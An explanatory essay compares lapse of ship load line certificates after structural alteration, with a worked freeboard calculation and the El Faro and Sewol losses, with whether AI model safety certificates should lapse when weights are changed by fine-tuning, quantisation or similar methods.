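# Ship surveys after structural alteration, and whether an AI model's certificate should lapse when its weights are changed

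## What a safety certificate covers, and what changes when a model's weights change

A safety certificate states that a particular ship, product or AI model met certain requirements when an assessor examined it, and sets conditions on its use. The assessor examines one version, which the owner or maker may later alter. For example, a shipyard adds a deck, a carmaker sends out new braking software, or an AI company trains its model further. Under a settled rule in international shipping, a ship's load line certificate, which fixes how deeply the crew may load the ship, becomes invalid if the owner alters the hull so much that the ship would need more freeboard (the height from the waterline up to the freeboard deck). AI models change far more often than hulls do. Whether a similar rule could work for them depends on which changes count as material: large changes, changes with a large measured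 effect on behaviour, or changes that reduce the safety margin the assessor certified.

Firms that build on AI models already face this problem, because they typically reach a model over the internet under a fixed name, and the developer can replace the model behind that name. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on using language models to apply legal rules, documents unannounced changes of this kind and raises the question of how anyone can certify a system when its underlying model can change a moment later. It proposes having a recorded version of the model write the rules once, then testing those rules and running them unchanged. This suits tasks where the model's output can be saved and reused, but most products call the model again for every question.

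Firms that retrain their own models meet the same difficulty. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) states that "one checkpoint does not describe the next version". The paper proposes making claims about the training recipe instead, which would cover versions that do not exist yet. An auditor would then need the recipe and the training data to rerun it, which is much more than developers usually hand over.

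### What a certificate asserts, and how it ends

A safety certificate records that an identified object met a written standard on a certain date, usually with conditions such as a maximum load or a permitted use. It does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. *Controllable AI* (2026) uses the word in a stricter, mathematical sense, to mean a proved guarantee that holds for any user prompt and comes with the conditions under which it can fail. A benchmark score is weaker because it measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions, which developers can train towards. But the proofs so far concern single features or layers of a model, so a certificate for a whole model would for now have to rest on tests.

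Governments issue some certificates themselves and delegate others to private bodies that employ the necessary engineers. For many ordinary products, the law lets makers declare that their own products meet the requirements. Most people who rely on these documents, such as port officials, insurers and cargo owners, cannot examine the object themselves. For an AI model, those relying on the document might be a hospital, the firm that built the hospital's software on the model, and the insurers of both.

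A certificate can stop being valid in three ways. It lapses automatically, without an official's decision, when a set date passes or the owner makes an alteration of a kind described in the rule. An authority can also suspend it until the holder corrects a fault, or cancel it, in which case the holder has to apply again.

For AI, lapse differs from suspension and cancellation mainly in who has to notice the change. An authority can suspend or cancel a certificate only if it hears about the change. A certificate can lapse without an authority acting, but the developer must then be able to tell, before making a change, whether it would cause a lapse. If the test is vague, the developer has to guess, and everyone else may go on relying on a certificate that is already void.

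### Weights, and the ways developers change them

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The architecture fixes the order of the operations. The weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers used in these operations, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. During training, a program measures the error in the model's predictions, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this many times.

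The longest training run, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection. Developers make many of their later changes to the weights with the same procedure, using different data or a different measure of error. In continued pretraining, the model keeps predicting raw text, often newer text or text from one field such as medicine. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of questions and good answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards instead of example answers. It produces its own attempts, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, classes all three as fine-tuning, in the broad sense of any further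 training of an existing model.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices to it. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. The developer can keep the addition as a separate small file or merge it by computing *W* + *BA*, which changes nearly every number in the matrix. The model behaves the same either way, so the same modification can be said to change 0.4% of the weights or almost all of them.

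Other methods make a model smaller or remove something from it. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the possible values per weight from up to 65,536 to 16 within a block, and shrinks a model of 100 billion weights from about 200 gigabytes to about 50. Pruning deletes weights or whole groups of them. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, for instance about weapons. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs or internal representations of a "teacher". Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that distilled, pruned and quantised models inherit much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. But a distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, so a certificate attached to one set of weights would not cover the student, even though it may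 have the abilities that worried the assessor.

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect unlearning, pruning and quantisation mostly to degrade performance, and they note that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. But a modification can still make a model less safe by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

They also identify where the comparison with ships is weakest. A naval architect can calculate from the drawings what a new deck will do to a hull. Deep learning developers have no general method for predicting how a model will behave after further training before they have seen the new data. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for proving limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would arrive soon. For now, an assessor therefore has to measure a modified model's behaviour after the change.

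### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model reaches its users inside a larger system, which the developer can change without changing the model's weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or send messages. Scaffolding is software that calls the model repeatedly, splits a job into steps and may run many copies at once. Sampling settings control how the system picks a token from the model's probabilities, or how many answers it generates before choosing one. Safeguards include filters that block certain questions or answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts.

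Researchers disagree about which of these count as changing the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count prompts, scaffolding, tools or sampling as part of the model, though they accept that these can improve its performance on some tasks. They hold that when a chatbot remembers facts about a user, only the input has changed. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, catalogue 48 ways to adapt a trained model, including prompts and document retrieval. They leave out filters, moderation and human review, but say that regulators may still care about them. The two groups also disagree about whether steering, which adds numbers to a model's intermediate results while it runs, counts as a change.

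The disagreement affects when a certificate should lapse. Switching off a filter may make a product far less safe without changing any weights, so a rule based only on the weights would leave the certificate in force. Converting the weights to another file format, or running them on different chips with identical results, changes nothing that an assessor would care about. A rule that ended certificates after any change to the stored file would therefore end some for no reason.

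### What assessors measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. They might give it vulnerable software and count how many working attacks it produces. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists such evaluations among the recommended practices for assessing "potentially dangerous behaviours". The result applies to the model combined with the prompts, tools and running time that the testers gave it.

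A safeguard test examines the system that users interact with. Testers pose as attackers, try to get help that the system should withhold, and record how often they succeed and how much work it takes. An assessor may judge a model acceptable because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because it has the ability but the safeguards work. A new filter affects only the second reason. Fine-tuning can undermine both, since a model's tendency to refuse depends partly on its weights.

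Either kind of test can miss a change it was not designed to detect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes medical training that changed a tenth of a model's legal answers but left average accuracy about the same, so a check of accuracy alone would have passed the model.

Testing takes time and money, so lawmakers often fall back on a quantity that developers can work out in advance: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should move takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

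training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count includes only the weights in use.) Fine-tuning all of that model's weights on 50 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one part in 200,000 of the original. With LoRA it would be closer to 2 × 10¹⁹, because the program can skip calculating updates for the frozen weights.

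Legal thresholds are far higher than such figures. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have covered a model made by fine-tuning another covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That is a million times the compute in the example. The same paper says compute has the advantage that regulators can measure and verify it, but warns that it is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. This problem is greater for modifications than for original training runs, because steering and the direct editing of stored facts can change behaviour substantially with almost no compute, as Afdideh and colleagues note, drawing on work by Hacker and Holweg.

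### AI model certificates in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to issue a general safety certificate for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so an "AI model certificate" is still a proposal. Four existing arrangements come closest. The EU places duties on developers of such models. *The New Framework* (McCann, 2026) reports that in May Microsoft, Google and xAI accepted testing before release by American and British government institutes. Three American states have laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys. China registers AI products under what the James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, describes as a licensing regime.

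Australia, Britain and Singapore have each stopped short of requiring safety certificates for AI models. Australia's government confirmed in December 2025 that it would not go ahead with a ten-part plan for mandatory rules. Nine parts were identical to an existing voluntary standard. The tenth, according to *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, was a duty to undergo conformity assessment, the procedure of audits and certificates used for other products. In Britain, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has just rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models because, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the country could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone. Singapore chose to accredit testing firms rather than certify models, under a programme planned to start by the third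 quarter of 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

The American position is less clear. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In September, six companies also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents this as a continuation of self-regulation.

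In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, disputes that any of this is voluntary. It points to the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order, and to OpenAI's decision later that month to limit a release at the government's request. Those events suggest that a large developer now needs the government's consent in practice, but consent to a release is different from a certificate. The framework was still unpublished in October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so a hospital or an insurer cannot find out what requirements an approved model met. The order also has no provision for a model that its developer changes after the government has seen it.

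## The Load Line Convention: surveys, alterations and the recalculated freeboard

The International Convention on Load Lines of 1966 limits how deeply merchant ships may load. It succeeded a 1930 convention and was modified by a protocol that governments adopted in 1988 and that took effect in February 2000. The present rules apply to most merchant ships of at least 24 metres on international voyages, but not to warships, fishing vessels or private yachts. A ship covered by the rules may not leave on an international voyage without a survey, load line marks on its sides and a certificate. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency publishes the consolidated text, with guidance for its own inspectors, as *Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on International Load Line* (2023).

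### What freeboard protects

The freeboard deck is normally the uppermost complete deck exposed to the weather, provided that all its openings have permanent means of closing. The sealed part of the hull above the waterline is the ship's reserve buoyancy. If a hold floods, or a wave leaves a few hundred tonnes of water on deck, the ship sinks deeper until enough of that sealed volume is under water to carry the extra weight, and it founders if there is not enough.

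*Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on International Load Line* lists six principles behind the convention, taken from a document of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. They are reserve buoyancy, hull strength, protection of the crew, stability (including after damage), watertight closing of exposed openings, and a limit on how much water comes over the deck. Loading depth affects all of them to some degree. A heavily loaded hull is subject to greater forces in waves, its deck edge goes under at a smaller angle of heel, and more water sweeps the places where people work.

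A ship's assigned freeboard also depends on its fittings. Hatch covers, doors, ventilators, guard rails and freeing ports (openings that let water drain off the deck) must meet standards known as the conditions of assignment. A ship with a broken hatch cover doesn't have the reserve buoyancy that the calculation assumed, even if its freeboard is ample.

### The survey cycle

Article 14 provides for three kinds of survey. Before a ship enters service, a surveyor inspects all the structure and equipment that the convention covers. A renewal survey, at least every five years, again has to establish that the ship fully complies. In between comes a shorter annual survey, within three months either side of the certificate's anniversary date. The surveyor then checks that:

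- nobody has altered the hull or superstructures in a way that "would affect the calculations determining the position of the load line";
- the closing appliances, guard rails, freeing ports and crew access are still in effective condition;
- the marks on the ship's sides are correct and permanent;
- the master has the required loading and stability information.

After a satisfactory annual survey, the surveyor endorses the certificate. Without that endorsement, the certificate ceases to be valid. Under the British guidance, a surveyor can restore it, with headquarters' agreement, by carrying out the missed survey late. This survey is stricter the longer the delay.

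Under Article 19 a certificate lasts five years at most. British officials count the period from the last day the surveyor inspected the ship in dry dock or otherwise out of the water. Docking is therefore a routine part of keeping a certificate, and a ship doesn't lose it by going into a yard.

If the surveying body has finished a renewal survey but can't issue the new certificate in time, it may extend the old one by up to five months, but only if no alteration has affected the ship's freeboard. The Administration (the flag state's government) may extend a certificate by up to three months so that a ship can reach the port where its survey is due. Ships on short voyages can get a one-month extension.

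### Who surveys, and who answers for the result

Article 13 assigns the work to officers of the Administration, which may instead entrust it to surveyors it nominates or organisations it recognises. The recognised organisations are mostly classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for building ships and inspect ships against them. A recognised society must follow an international code for such organisations.

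Even when it delegates the survey, the Administration "fully guarantees the completeness and efficiency of the surveys and marking", and under Article 16 it assumes full responsibility for the certificate. A foreign port officer who intervenes against a ship writes to the flag state's consul or diplomatic representative.

The *Merchant Shipping (International Load Line Convention) (Amendment) Regulations 2018* let the British transport secretary authorise others, such as classification societies, to assign freeboards, with or without conditions. They provide that an authorised body is not a servant or agent of the Crown. The secretary can also take back a particular survey or a whole class of them. The owner is responsible for applying for surveys on time.

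### Permission for changes between surveys

Once any survey is complete, Article 15 requires the Administration's sanction for any change to the structure, equipment, arrangements, material or scantlings (the dimensions of the plates, frames and beams) that the survey covered. The article sets no minimum size for a change, so on a literal reading an owner needs permission even to move a ventilator. Britain's 2018 regulations require approval only for a "material alteration", and they make the owner and the master responsible for obtaining it.

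Under Article 10, an altered ship must at least continue to comply with the requirements that applied to it before. Where the work is "of a major character", the ship should meet the requirements for a new ship, as far as the Administration thinks reasonable and practicable. The convention doesn't define "major", so the Administration has to decide whether the work qualifies, as well as how much of the modern standard the owner can reasonably be expected to meet. The provision stops an owner from rebuilding most of an old ship while keeping all of its old exemptions.

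Neither article determines whether the existing certificate remains valid. An owner who moves a ventilator without permission breaches Article 15, but the certificate may well remain valid. Removing a large superstructure with permission complies with Article 15, but the owner may still lose the certificate because the ship now needs a different load line.

The British regulations set out two ways for an altered ship to stay within the rules, and the choice between them depends on a calculation. The assigning authority can inspect the work, satisfy itself that the freeboards need not change, and enter full particulars in a record that stays on board. Or it can assign new freeboards, in which case the ship needs new marks and a new certificate.

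### The test in Article 19(9)(a)

Under Article 19(9)(a), a certificate "shall cease to be valid" when "material alterations have taken place in the hull or superstructures of the ship" that are "such as would necessitate the assignment of an increased freeboard". Under the same article, a certificate also lapses when fittings are no longer in effective condition, when an annual endorsement is missing, or when a loss of structural strength makes the ship unsafe. A separate paragraph ends the certificate when the ship moves to another state's flag.

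Under ground (a), an alteration is a reason to cancel the certificate only if it means the ship needs more freeboard, regardless of how much steel the yard cut or welded or what the job cost. If the alteration would let the ship load deeper, the certificate stays in force, and the owner can apply for a new one or keep using the old mark.

The word "would" also means that the certificate ends if a correct calculation would produce a larger freeboard than the one on the certificate, even if nobody has assigned or calculated it.

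It is less clear how small an increase counts. The article gives no minimum, and "material" could be read to exclude trivial changes or to cover any increase. The International Association of Classification Societies took the strict view on a related question. Ships from before the 1966 convention can use its rules to load deeper only if they meet all of its requirements, and the association allows no relaxation even for an extra 25 or 50 mm of draught.

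### Calculating the freeboard of a 122-metre cargo ship

The calculation is in Regulations 27 to 40 of the convention's first annex. The ship in this example is invented, but every table value and formula comes from the official text. It is a dry cargo ship with weathertight steel hatch covers, and its length under the rules, *L*, is 122 metres. Three enclosed, full-width superstructures stand on the freeboard deck: a forecastle of 12.2 metres at the bow, a bridge of 24.4 metres in the middle and a poop of 24.4 metres at the stern. Together they cover half the ship's length.

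Regulation 27 divides ships into two types. Type A ships carry only liquids in bulk and have small, watertight openings in their decks. All other ships are Type B. At 122 metres, the tabular freeboard is 1,494 mm for Type A and 1,729 mm for Type B, so a dry cargo ship needs 235 mm more freeboard because of its larger hatches. Older portable hatch covers under tarpaulins would add another 91 mm.

**Block coefficient.** This is the volume of the underwater hull divided by the volume of a box of the same length, breadth and draught. The tables suit a coefficient of up to 0.68. A fuller hull displaces more water for its length and needs more in reserve, so Regulation 30 multiplies the tabular figure by (*C*b + 0.68) / 1.36. The example ship has a coefficient of 0.75:

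1,729 × (0.75 + 0.68) / 1.36 = 1,818 mm

**Depth.** The tables assume that the hull is no deeper than one fifteenth of its length, here 8.13 metres. This ship's depth for freeboard, *D*, is 10.00 metres, made up of 9.985 metres of moulded depth and 15 mm of deck plating. For ships of 120 metres or more, Regulation 31 adds 250 mm for each metre of excess:

(10.00 − 8.13) × 250 = 467 mm

Enclosed superstructures add sealed volume above the freeboard deck, so the Convention allows a deduction from the freeboard for them. They count in full only if they reach a standard height, which is 2.27 metres for a ship of this length, and all three do. Regulation 37 sets the deduction at 1,070 mm when superstructures cover the ship from end to end. When they cover half the length, its table allows 41% of that, or 439 mm.

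**Sheer** is the upward curve of the deck towards the bow and stern. Regulation 38 gives a standard curve, measured at seven points along the ship. For a ship of this length, it rises 1,267 mm at the stern and 2,533 mm at the bow, and its weighted average height is 634 mm. The example ship has half the standard sheer at every point, so its average deficiency is 317 mm. Superstructures make up for some of the missing sheer, so the rule multiplies the deficiency by 0.75 − *S*/2*L*, where *S* is their total length. With half the ship covered, the multiplier is 0.5 and 158 mm is added to the freeboard.

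The sum is then:

1,818 + 467 − 439 + 158 = 2,004 mm

**Bow height.** A ship can pass all these steps and still have a bow that is too low for heavy seas. Regulation 39 therefore sets a minimum height from the summer waterline to the exposed deck at the bow:

*F*b = (6,075(*L*/100) − 1,875(*L*/100)² + 200(*L*/100)³) × (2.08 + 0.609*C*b − 1.603*C*wf − 0.0129*L*/*d*₁)

Here *C*wf describes how full the forward half of the waterplane is (0.80 for this ship), and *d*₁ is 85% of the moulded depth, or 8.49 metres. The first bracket comes to 4,984 and the second to 1.069, giving a minimum of 5,327 mm. The ship has 2,004 mm of freeboard, 1,267 mm of sheer at the bow and a forecastle 2,270 mm high. These add up to 5,541 mm, which is 214 mm above the minimum. The hull must also have at least 66.5 square metres of side area above water in the foremost 15% of the length, and this ship has about 81.

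The summer freeboard is therefore 2,004 mm, and the ship may load to a draught of 7,996 mm. The tropical line is 167 mm, or one forty-eighth of that draught, above the summer line, and the winter line is the same distance below it.

### Altering the same ship

Suppose the owner removes the bridge to make room for deck cargo. The superstructures then cover only 30% of the length, so the ship gets 21% of the full deduction instead of 41%. The multiplier for missing sheer also rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The table compares this alteration with two others, with all figures in millimetres.

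| | As built | Bridge removed | Bridge lengthened by 12.2 m | Forecastle shortened by 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular freeboard, corrected for block coefficient | 1,818 | 1,818 | 1,818 | 1,818 |
| Depth | +467 | +467 | +467 | +467 |
| Superstructures | −439 | −225 | −556 | 0 |
| Sheer | +158 | +190 | +143 | +164 |
| Freeboard before the bow check | 2,004 | 2,250 | 1,872 | 2,449 |
| Bow height (minimum 5,327) | 5,541 | 5,787 | 5,409 | 3,716 |
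| Summer freeboard | 2,004 | 2,250 | 1,872 | 4,060 |

Removing the bridge raises the required freeboard by 246 mm, so the certificate ceases to be valid. If the waterplane measures about 1,900 square metres, the ship's cargo and other weight must fall by roughly 480 tonnes. Removing the steel has made the ship lighter, but it must float higher than before because it has lost sealed volume above the deck.

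Lengthening the bridge, by contrast, reduces the required freeboard by 132 mm, so the certificate stays in force as far as ground (a) is concerned. The bow height rule limits this reduction. If the owner doubled the bridge's length instead, the earlier steps would give a freeboard of 1,738 mm, but that would leave the bow too low, and the rule would require 1,790 mm.

Cutting 4 metres off the forecastle roughly doubles the required freeboard, although the yard removed six times that length of superstructure with the bridge. A Type B ship gets no superstructure deduction if its forecastle is shorter than 7% of its length, here 8.54 metres. The cut leaves 8.2 metres, so the ship loses the deduction for its bridge and poop as well. A forecastle that short doesn't count towards bow height either. In practice an owner would rebuild the forecastle or ask the Administration for special consideration,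 which Regulation 39 allows for exceptional operational needs.

Other alterations do not change the calculated freeboard. The owner could raise the bridge by a metre, since the rules give no credit for a bridge above standard height, or put a large deckhouse on top of it. A structure counts as a superstructure only if it stands on the freeboard deck and reaches the ship's sides, or comes within 4% of the ship's breadth of them, so a narrower deckhouse higher up does not affect the calculation.

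Such a deckhouse can still make the ship less safe, because weight high up reduces stability. This was one of the problems with the Korean ferry *Sewol*, which capsized in 2014. The convention deals with stability separately. The owner needs sanction for the work under Article 15, and the master must receive amended loading or stability information if the alteration materially affects it. If necessary, surveyors repeat the inclining test, in which they shift known weights across the deck and measure the heel to find the ship's centre of gravity. The Administration can also require more freeboard than the tables do, for example because the hull isn't strong enough for the deeper draught. An alteration that made such an increase necessary would presumably end the certificate too, even if the geometric calculation had not changed.

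Administrations may assign any ship a freeboard larger than the minimum. Suppose an identical sister ship had a freeboard of 2,300 mm from the start. Removing its bridge would raise the minimum to the same 2,250 mm, but its certificate would remain valid because its freeboard would still exceed the minimum. The same alteration ended the other ship's certificate. Whether a certificate lapses therefore depends on how far the assigned freeboard exceeded the minimum before the alteration, as well as on the size of the alteration's effect.

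### From cancellation to automatic lapse

An earlier version of the rule, Article 14 of the 1930 *International Load Line Convention*, covered alterations that either increased or reduced the freeboard. As printed in the New Zealand Gazette in 1934, it provided that the Administration "shall cancel" a certificate after material alterations "which affect the calculations of freeboard". The owner in the example, who made the ship fit to load deeper by lengthening the bridge, would have lost the certificate.

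The 1966 convention narrowed the relevant alterations to those that call for more freeboard, but the Administration still had to cancel the certificate. In the original text, the United Nations' *International Convention on Load Lines, 1966*, Article 19(3) provides that a certificate "shall be cancelled by the Administration" if one of the grounds exists. The 1988 amendments, reprinted in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Protocol of 1988 relating to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966*, replaced the article but kept its description of the alterations. Under the new article, the certificate "shall cease to be valid".

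The change in wording was probably substantive, since the 1966 text already distinguished automatic lapse from cancellation. Under its Article 19(5), a certificate "shall cease to be valid" when the ship moved to another flag, while alterations required cancellation. The 1988 protocol made certificates lapse automatically after alterations too. Its preamble mentions the need to harmonise surveys and certificates with other treaties, but gives no reason for this change.

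The older, wider test still applies in part. At the annual survey, the surveyor looks for alterations that would affect the calculations in either direction, and the five-month extension is available only if no alteration has affected the freeboard. So a surveyor may find and record a change that does not affect the certificate's validity.

The 1966 convention also changed the test for fittings. The 1930 convention required them to remain in as effective a condition as when the Administration issued the certificate, while the 1966 convention requires them to be in "an effective condition". The surveyor therefore now compares the fittings with a standard instead of with their own earlier condition. A ship that began with unusually good hatch covers could fail the 1930 test after some wear and still pass the 1966 one.

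Cancellation and lapse have different effects in the period before the Administration learns of an alteration. Suppose a yard removes the bridge in March, the ship returns to service, and the Administration learns of the work in July. Under the 1966 wording, the certificate would remain in force from March to July, and other governments would have to accept it. Under the 1988 wording, it would end in March, and the ship would have no valid certificate for any international voyage after that.

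Automatic lapse also has drawbacks. A cancellation is a dated decision that the owner can contest. When the British transport secretary proposes to cancel a certificate, the 2018 regulations require written notice of the ground and a reasonable chance for the owner to respond, unless safety is urgent. When a certificate lapses, nobody sends a notice, and the document on board looks the same as before. Under the British guidance, any surveyor who becomes aware of one of the Article 19(9) circumstances should inform a line manager immediately, so enforcement still depends on someone noticing those circumstances.

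### Deterioration and suspension

Ships also change without anyone altering them. Plates corrode, hatch seals harden and frames crack. The convention covers much of this through its grounds on fittings and structural strength. British law also defines "alteration" to include deterioration, which brings corrosion within the rule on increased freeboard.

The definition is harder to reconcile with the duty to seek approval, because an owner can ask permission before cutting away a bridge but would not ask permission to let a deck rust. For deterioration, the duty can only mean that the owner must maintain the ship.

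For many faults, ending the certificate would be disproportionate, and the 2018 regulations provide for suspension. If an assigning authority decides that the ship or its equipment no longer corresponds substantially with the requirements, or that the ship can't sail without an unreasonable threat to human life or the marine environment, it must tell the owner or master what to put right. It may also suspend the certificate until this is done. If it does, it must immediately notify the owner in writing and, if the ship is in a foreign port, the maritime authorities there. The owner must then tell the master.

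Britain therefore uses lapse, suspension and cancellation to end or interrupt a certificate. A certificate lapses when an alteration requires more freeboard, or on the other grounds in Article 19(9). Suspension suits a fault that the owner can repair. Cancellation is for a certificate that was based on false or incorrect information, or for a ship that no longer meets its conditions of assignment. The grounds overlap, so a defective hatch cover could lead to any of the three, depending on how bad the defect is and who finds it.

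A master who takes a ship to sea without a valid certificate commits an offence, and both owner and master commit an offence if the ship is overloaded. For overloading, a court can add up to £1,000 to the ordinary fine for every complete centimetre by which the load line is under water, taking into account how much the overloading increased the ship's earning capacity. For a ship 246 mm too deep, the court could add up to £24,000.

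### Inspection in foreign ports

Article 21 lets officers in foreign ports inspect a ship. If the ship has a valid certificate on board, they may check only that it is not overloaded, that the position of its load line matches the certificate, and that alterations or neglected fittings have not left it "manifestly unfit to proceed to sea without danger to human life". If it is unfit, they may hold it only until it can sail without danger to the passengers or crew, and they must report to the flag state in writing.

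These limits protect trade. Since governments accept each other's certificates, a ship doesn't face a new survey in every port, and a port state can't use technical objections to harass foreign shipping. Britain has widened the check slightly: its officers may also consider whether a loss of structural strength has made the ship manifestly unfit, a ground that Article 21 leaves out.

The threshold is much higher than the one in Article 19. A ship that has lost its bridge and needs another 246 mm of freeboard no longer has a valid certificate, but few inspectors would call it manifestly unfit to sail.

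The "manifestly unfit" test dates from 1930, when an altered ship kept a valid certificate until its Administration cancelled it, and port officers needed a power to stop the worst cases in the meantime. Under the 1988 protocol the certificate lapses automatically. A ship whose alterations require more freeboard therefore has no valid certificate, and on a strict reading the limits on inspection no longer apply to it. The protocol's amendments to Article 21 only updated a cross-reference and the certificate's name.

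In practice the strict reading helps a port officer very little. The officer sees a certificate that is in date, carries the annual endorsements and matches the mark on the hull. To find out that it has lapsed, the officer would need to know what the ship's structure was when the Administration assigned its freeboard, and then redo the calculation.

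## El Faro and Sewol: two altered ships that were lost

The American cargo ship *El Faro* sank in a hurricane near the Bahamas on October 1, 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. The South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized in calm weather on April 16, 2014, killing 304 of the 476 people aboard. Shipyards had altered both ships, and classification societies had then approved them for service. *El Faro*'s owner spent about two years persuading the US Coast Guard that the alteration was not a major one. *Sewol*'s surveyors recognised that its alteration had made the ferry less stable and lowered its cargo limit, but the owner ignored the new limit.

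Both ships were on domestic voyages, so the load line convention did not bind them directly. The American load line rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic and Foreign Voyages by Sea*, cover domestic voyages as well as foreign ones. *El Faro*, sailing from Florida to Puerto Rico, carried a valid international load line certificate from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the classification society that assigns load lines for the US government. *Sewol* came under South Korea's ship safety law, and the Korean Register, also a classification society, surveyed it for the government.

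### El Faro's conversions

*El Faro* entered service in 1975 as a 700-foot (213-metre) ship for trailers and other wheeled cargo. The ship's history in the table comes from *Steam Ship El Faro* (2017), the report of the U.S. Coast Guard's board of investigation.

| Date | Work | How the authorities treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | New 90-foot midsection with an extra hold, a new deck for trailers, about 1,860 tonnes of fixed ballast | Major conversion |
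| 2005–06 | Trailer deck removed, main deck strengthened for stacked containers, about 4,950 tonnes more fixed ballast | Ruled major in 2002, then not major in 2004 |
| 2014 | Six tanks for carrying fructose, weighing about 100 tons empty | ABS surveyor attended, but ABS did not update the approved stability booklet |
| August–September 2015 | Ramps, winches, wiring and heating for a return to the Alaska trade, partly installed at sea | ABS was unaware of the weight changes |

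The fixed ballast was iron ore, which the yards put permanently into tanks at the bottom of the ship. The ore made the ship more stable, but the crew could no longer fill or empty those tanks to suit the cargo and the weather.

### The major conversion ruling

Under American law, a conversion is major if it substantially changes a ship's dimensions or carrying capacity, changes the type of ship, or substantially prolongs its life. The owner must then bring the entire ship up to current safety standards, as far as is reasonable and practicable. The load line convention has a similar provision for work "of a major character" but does not define the term. The local Coast Guard officer in charge of inspections decides what is practicable, and the board found that these officers had little guidance and reached inconsistent decisions.

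In 2002 the Coast Guard ruled that the planned container conversion was major, because the ship would carry more containers. The owner, TOTE, asked the Coast Guard several times to reconsider. In March 2004 a TOTE vice-president wrote that the number of containers was irrelevant: "Only the load line is the measure of capacity." The company also pointed out that the Coast Guard had not classed similar conversions, including those of two sister ships, as major.

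The Coast Guard reversed its ruling in November 2004. According to the board, it based the final decision on the "Precedence Principle", meaning that it followed earlier rulings on similar ships. This treats owners consistently, but a mistaken ruling on one ship is then repeated for the next. The Coast Guard had raised concerns about extra cargo capacity in earlier letters, yet it placed no restriction on that capacity in its November 2004 letter.

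The conversion then raised the measure that TOTE had proposed. Containers stacked on the main deck put weight high up, so the ship needed heavy ballast low down to stay stable, and the ballast made it float deeper. ABS assigned a new load line, which increased the permitted summer draught from 28 feet to 30 feet 1 inch (8.53 to 9.18 metres) and reduced the freeboard from 14 feet 1 inch to 12 feet 1 inch (4.30 to 3.68 metres). *Sinking of Cargo Vessel El Faro* (Young, 2017), a presentation by the investigator in charge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the added capacity as 1,414 containers.

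The Coast Guard's board concluded in 2017 that the conversion should have counted as major because it substantially increased the maximum draught, which most naval architects consider a principal dimension, and because the project made economic sense only if the ship carried more cargo. The NTSB's separate report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), reached the same conclusion. The ship had sailed for nine years under the 2004 ruling.

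The load line convention's own test would not have helped, because this alteration reduced the ship's freeboard rather than increasing it. After the 1992–93 conversion, ABS had approved a damage stability analysis, which estimates a ship's chances of surviving when the sea floods part of its hull. That analysis assumed the old draught. The board found that the extra two feet of draught had invalidated it, and that somebody should have done a new one. The naval architects had not, and ABS had no record of any.

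### What a different ruling would have changed

Ruling the conversion major would probably not have required the ship to be more stable. The board found that the stability standards in force in 2006 would likely have been the same as those applied to the 1992–93 conversion. Stricter standards took effect only in 2011.

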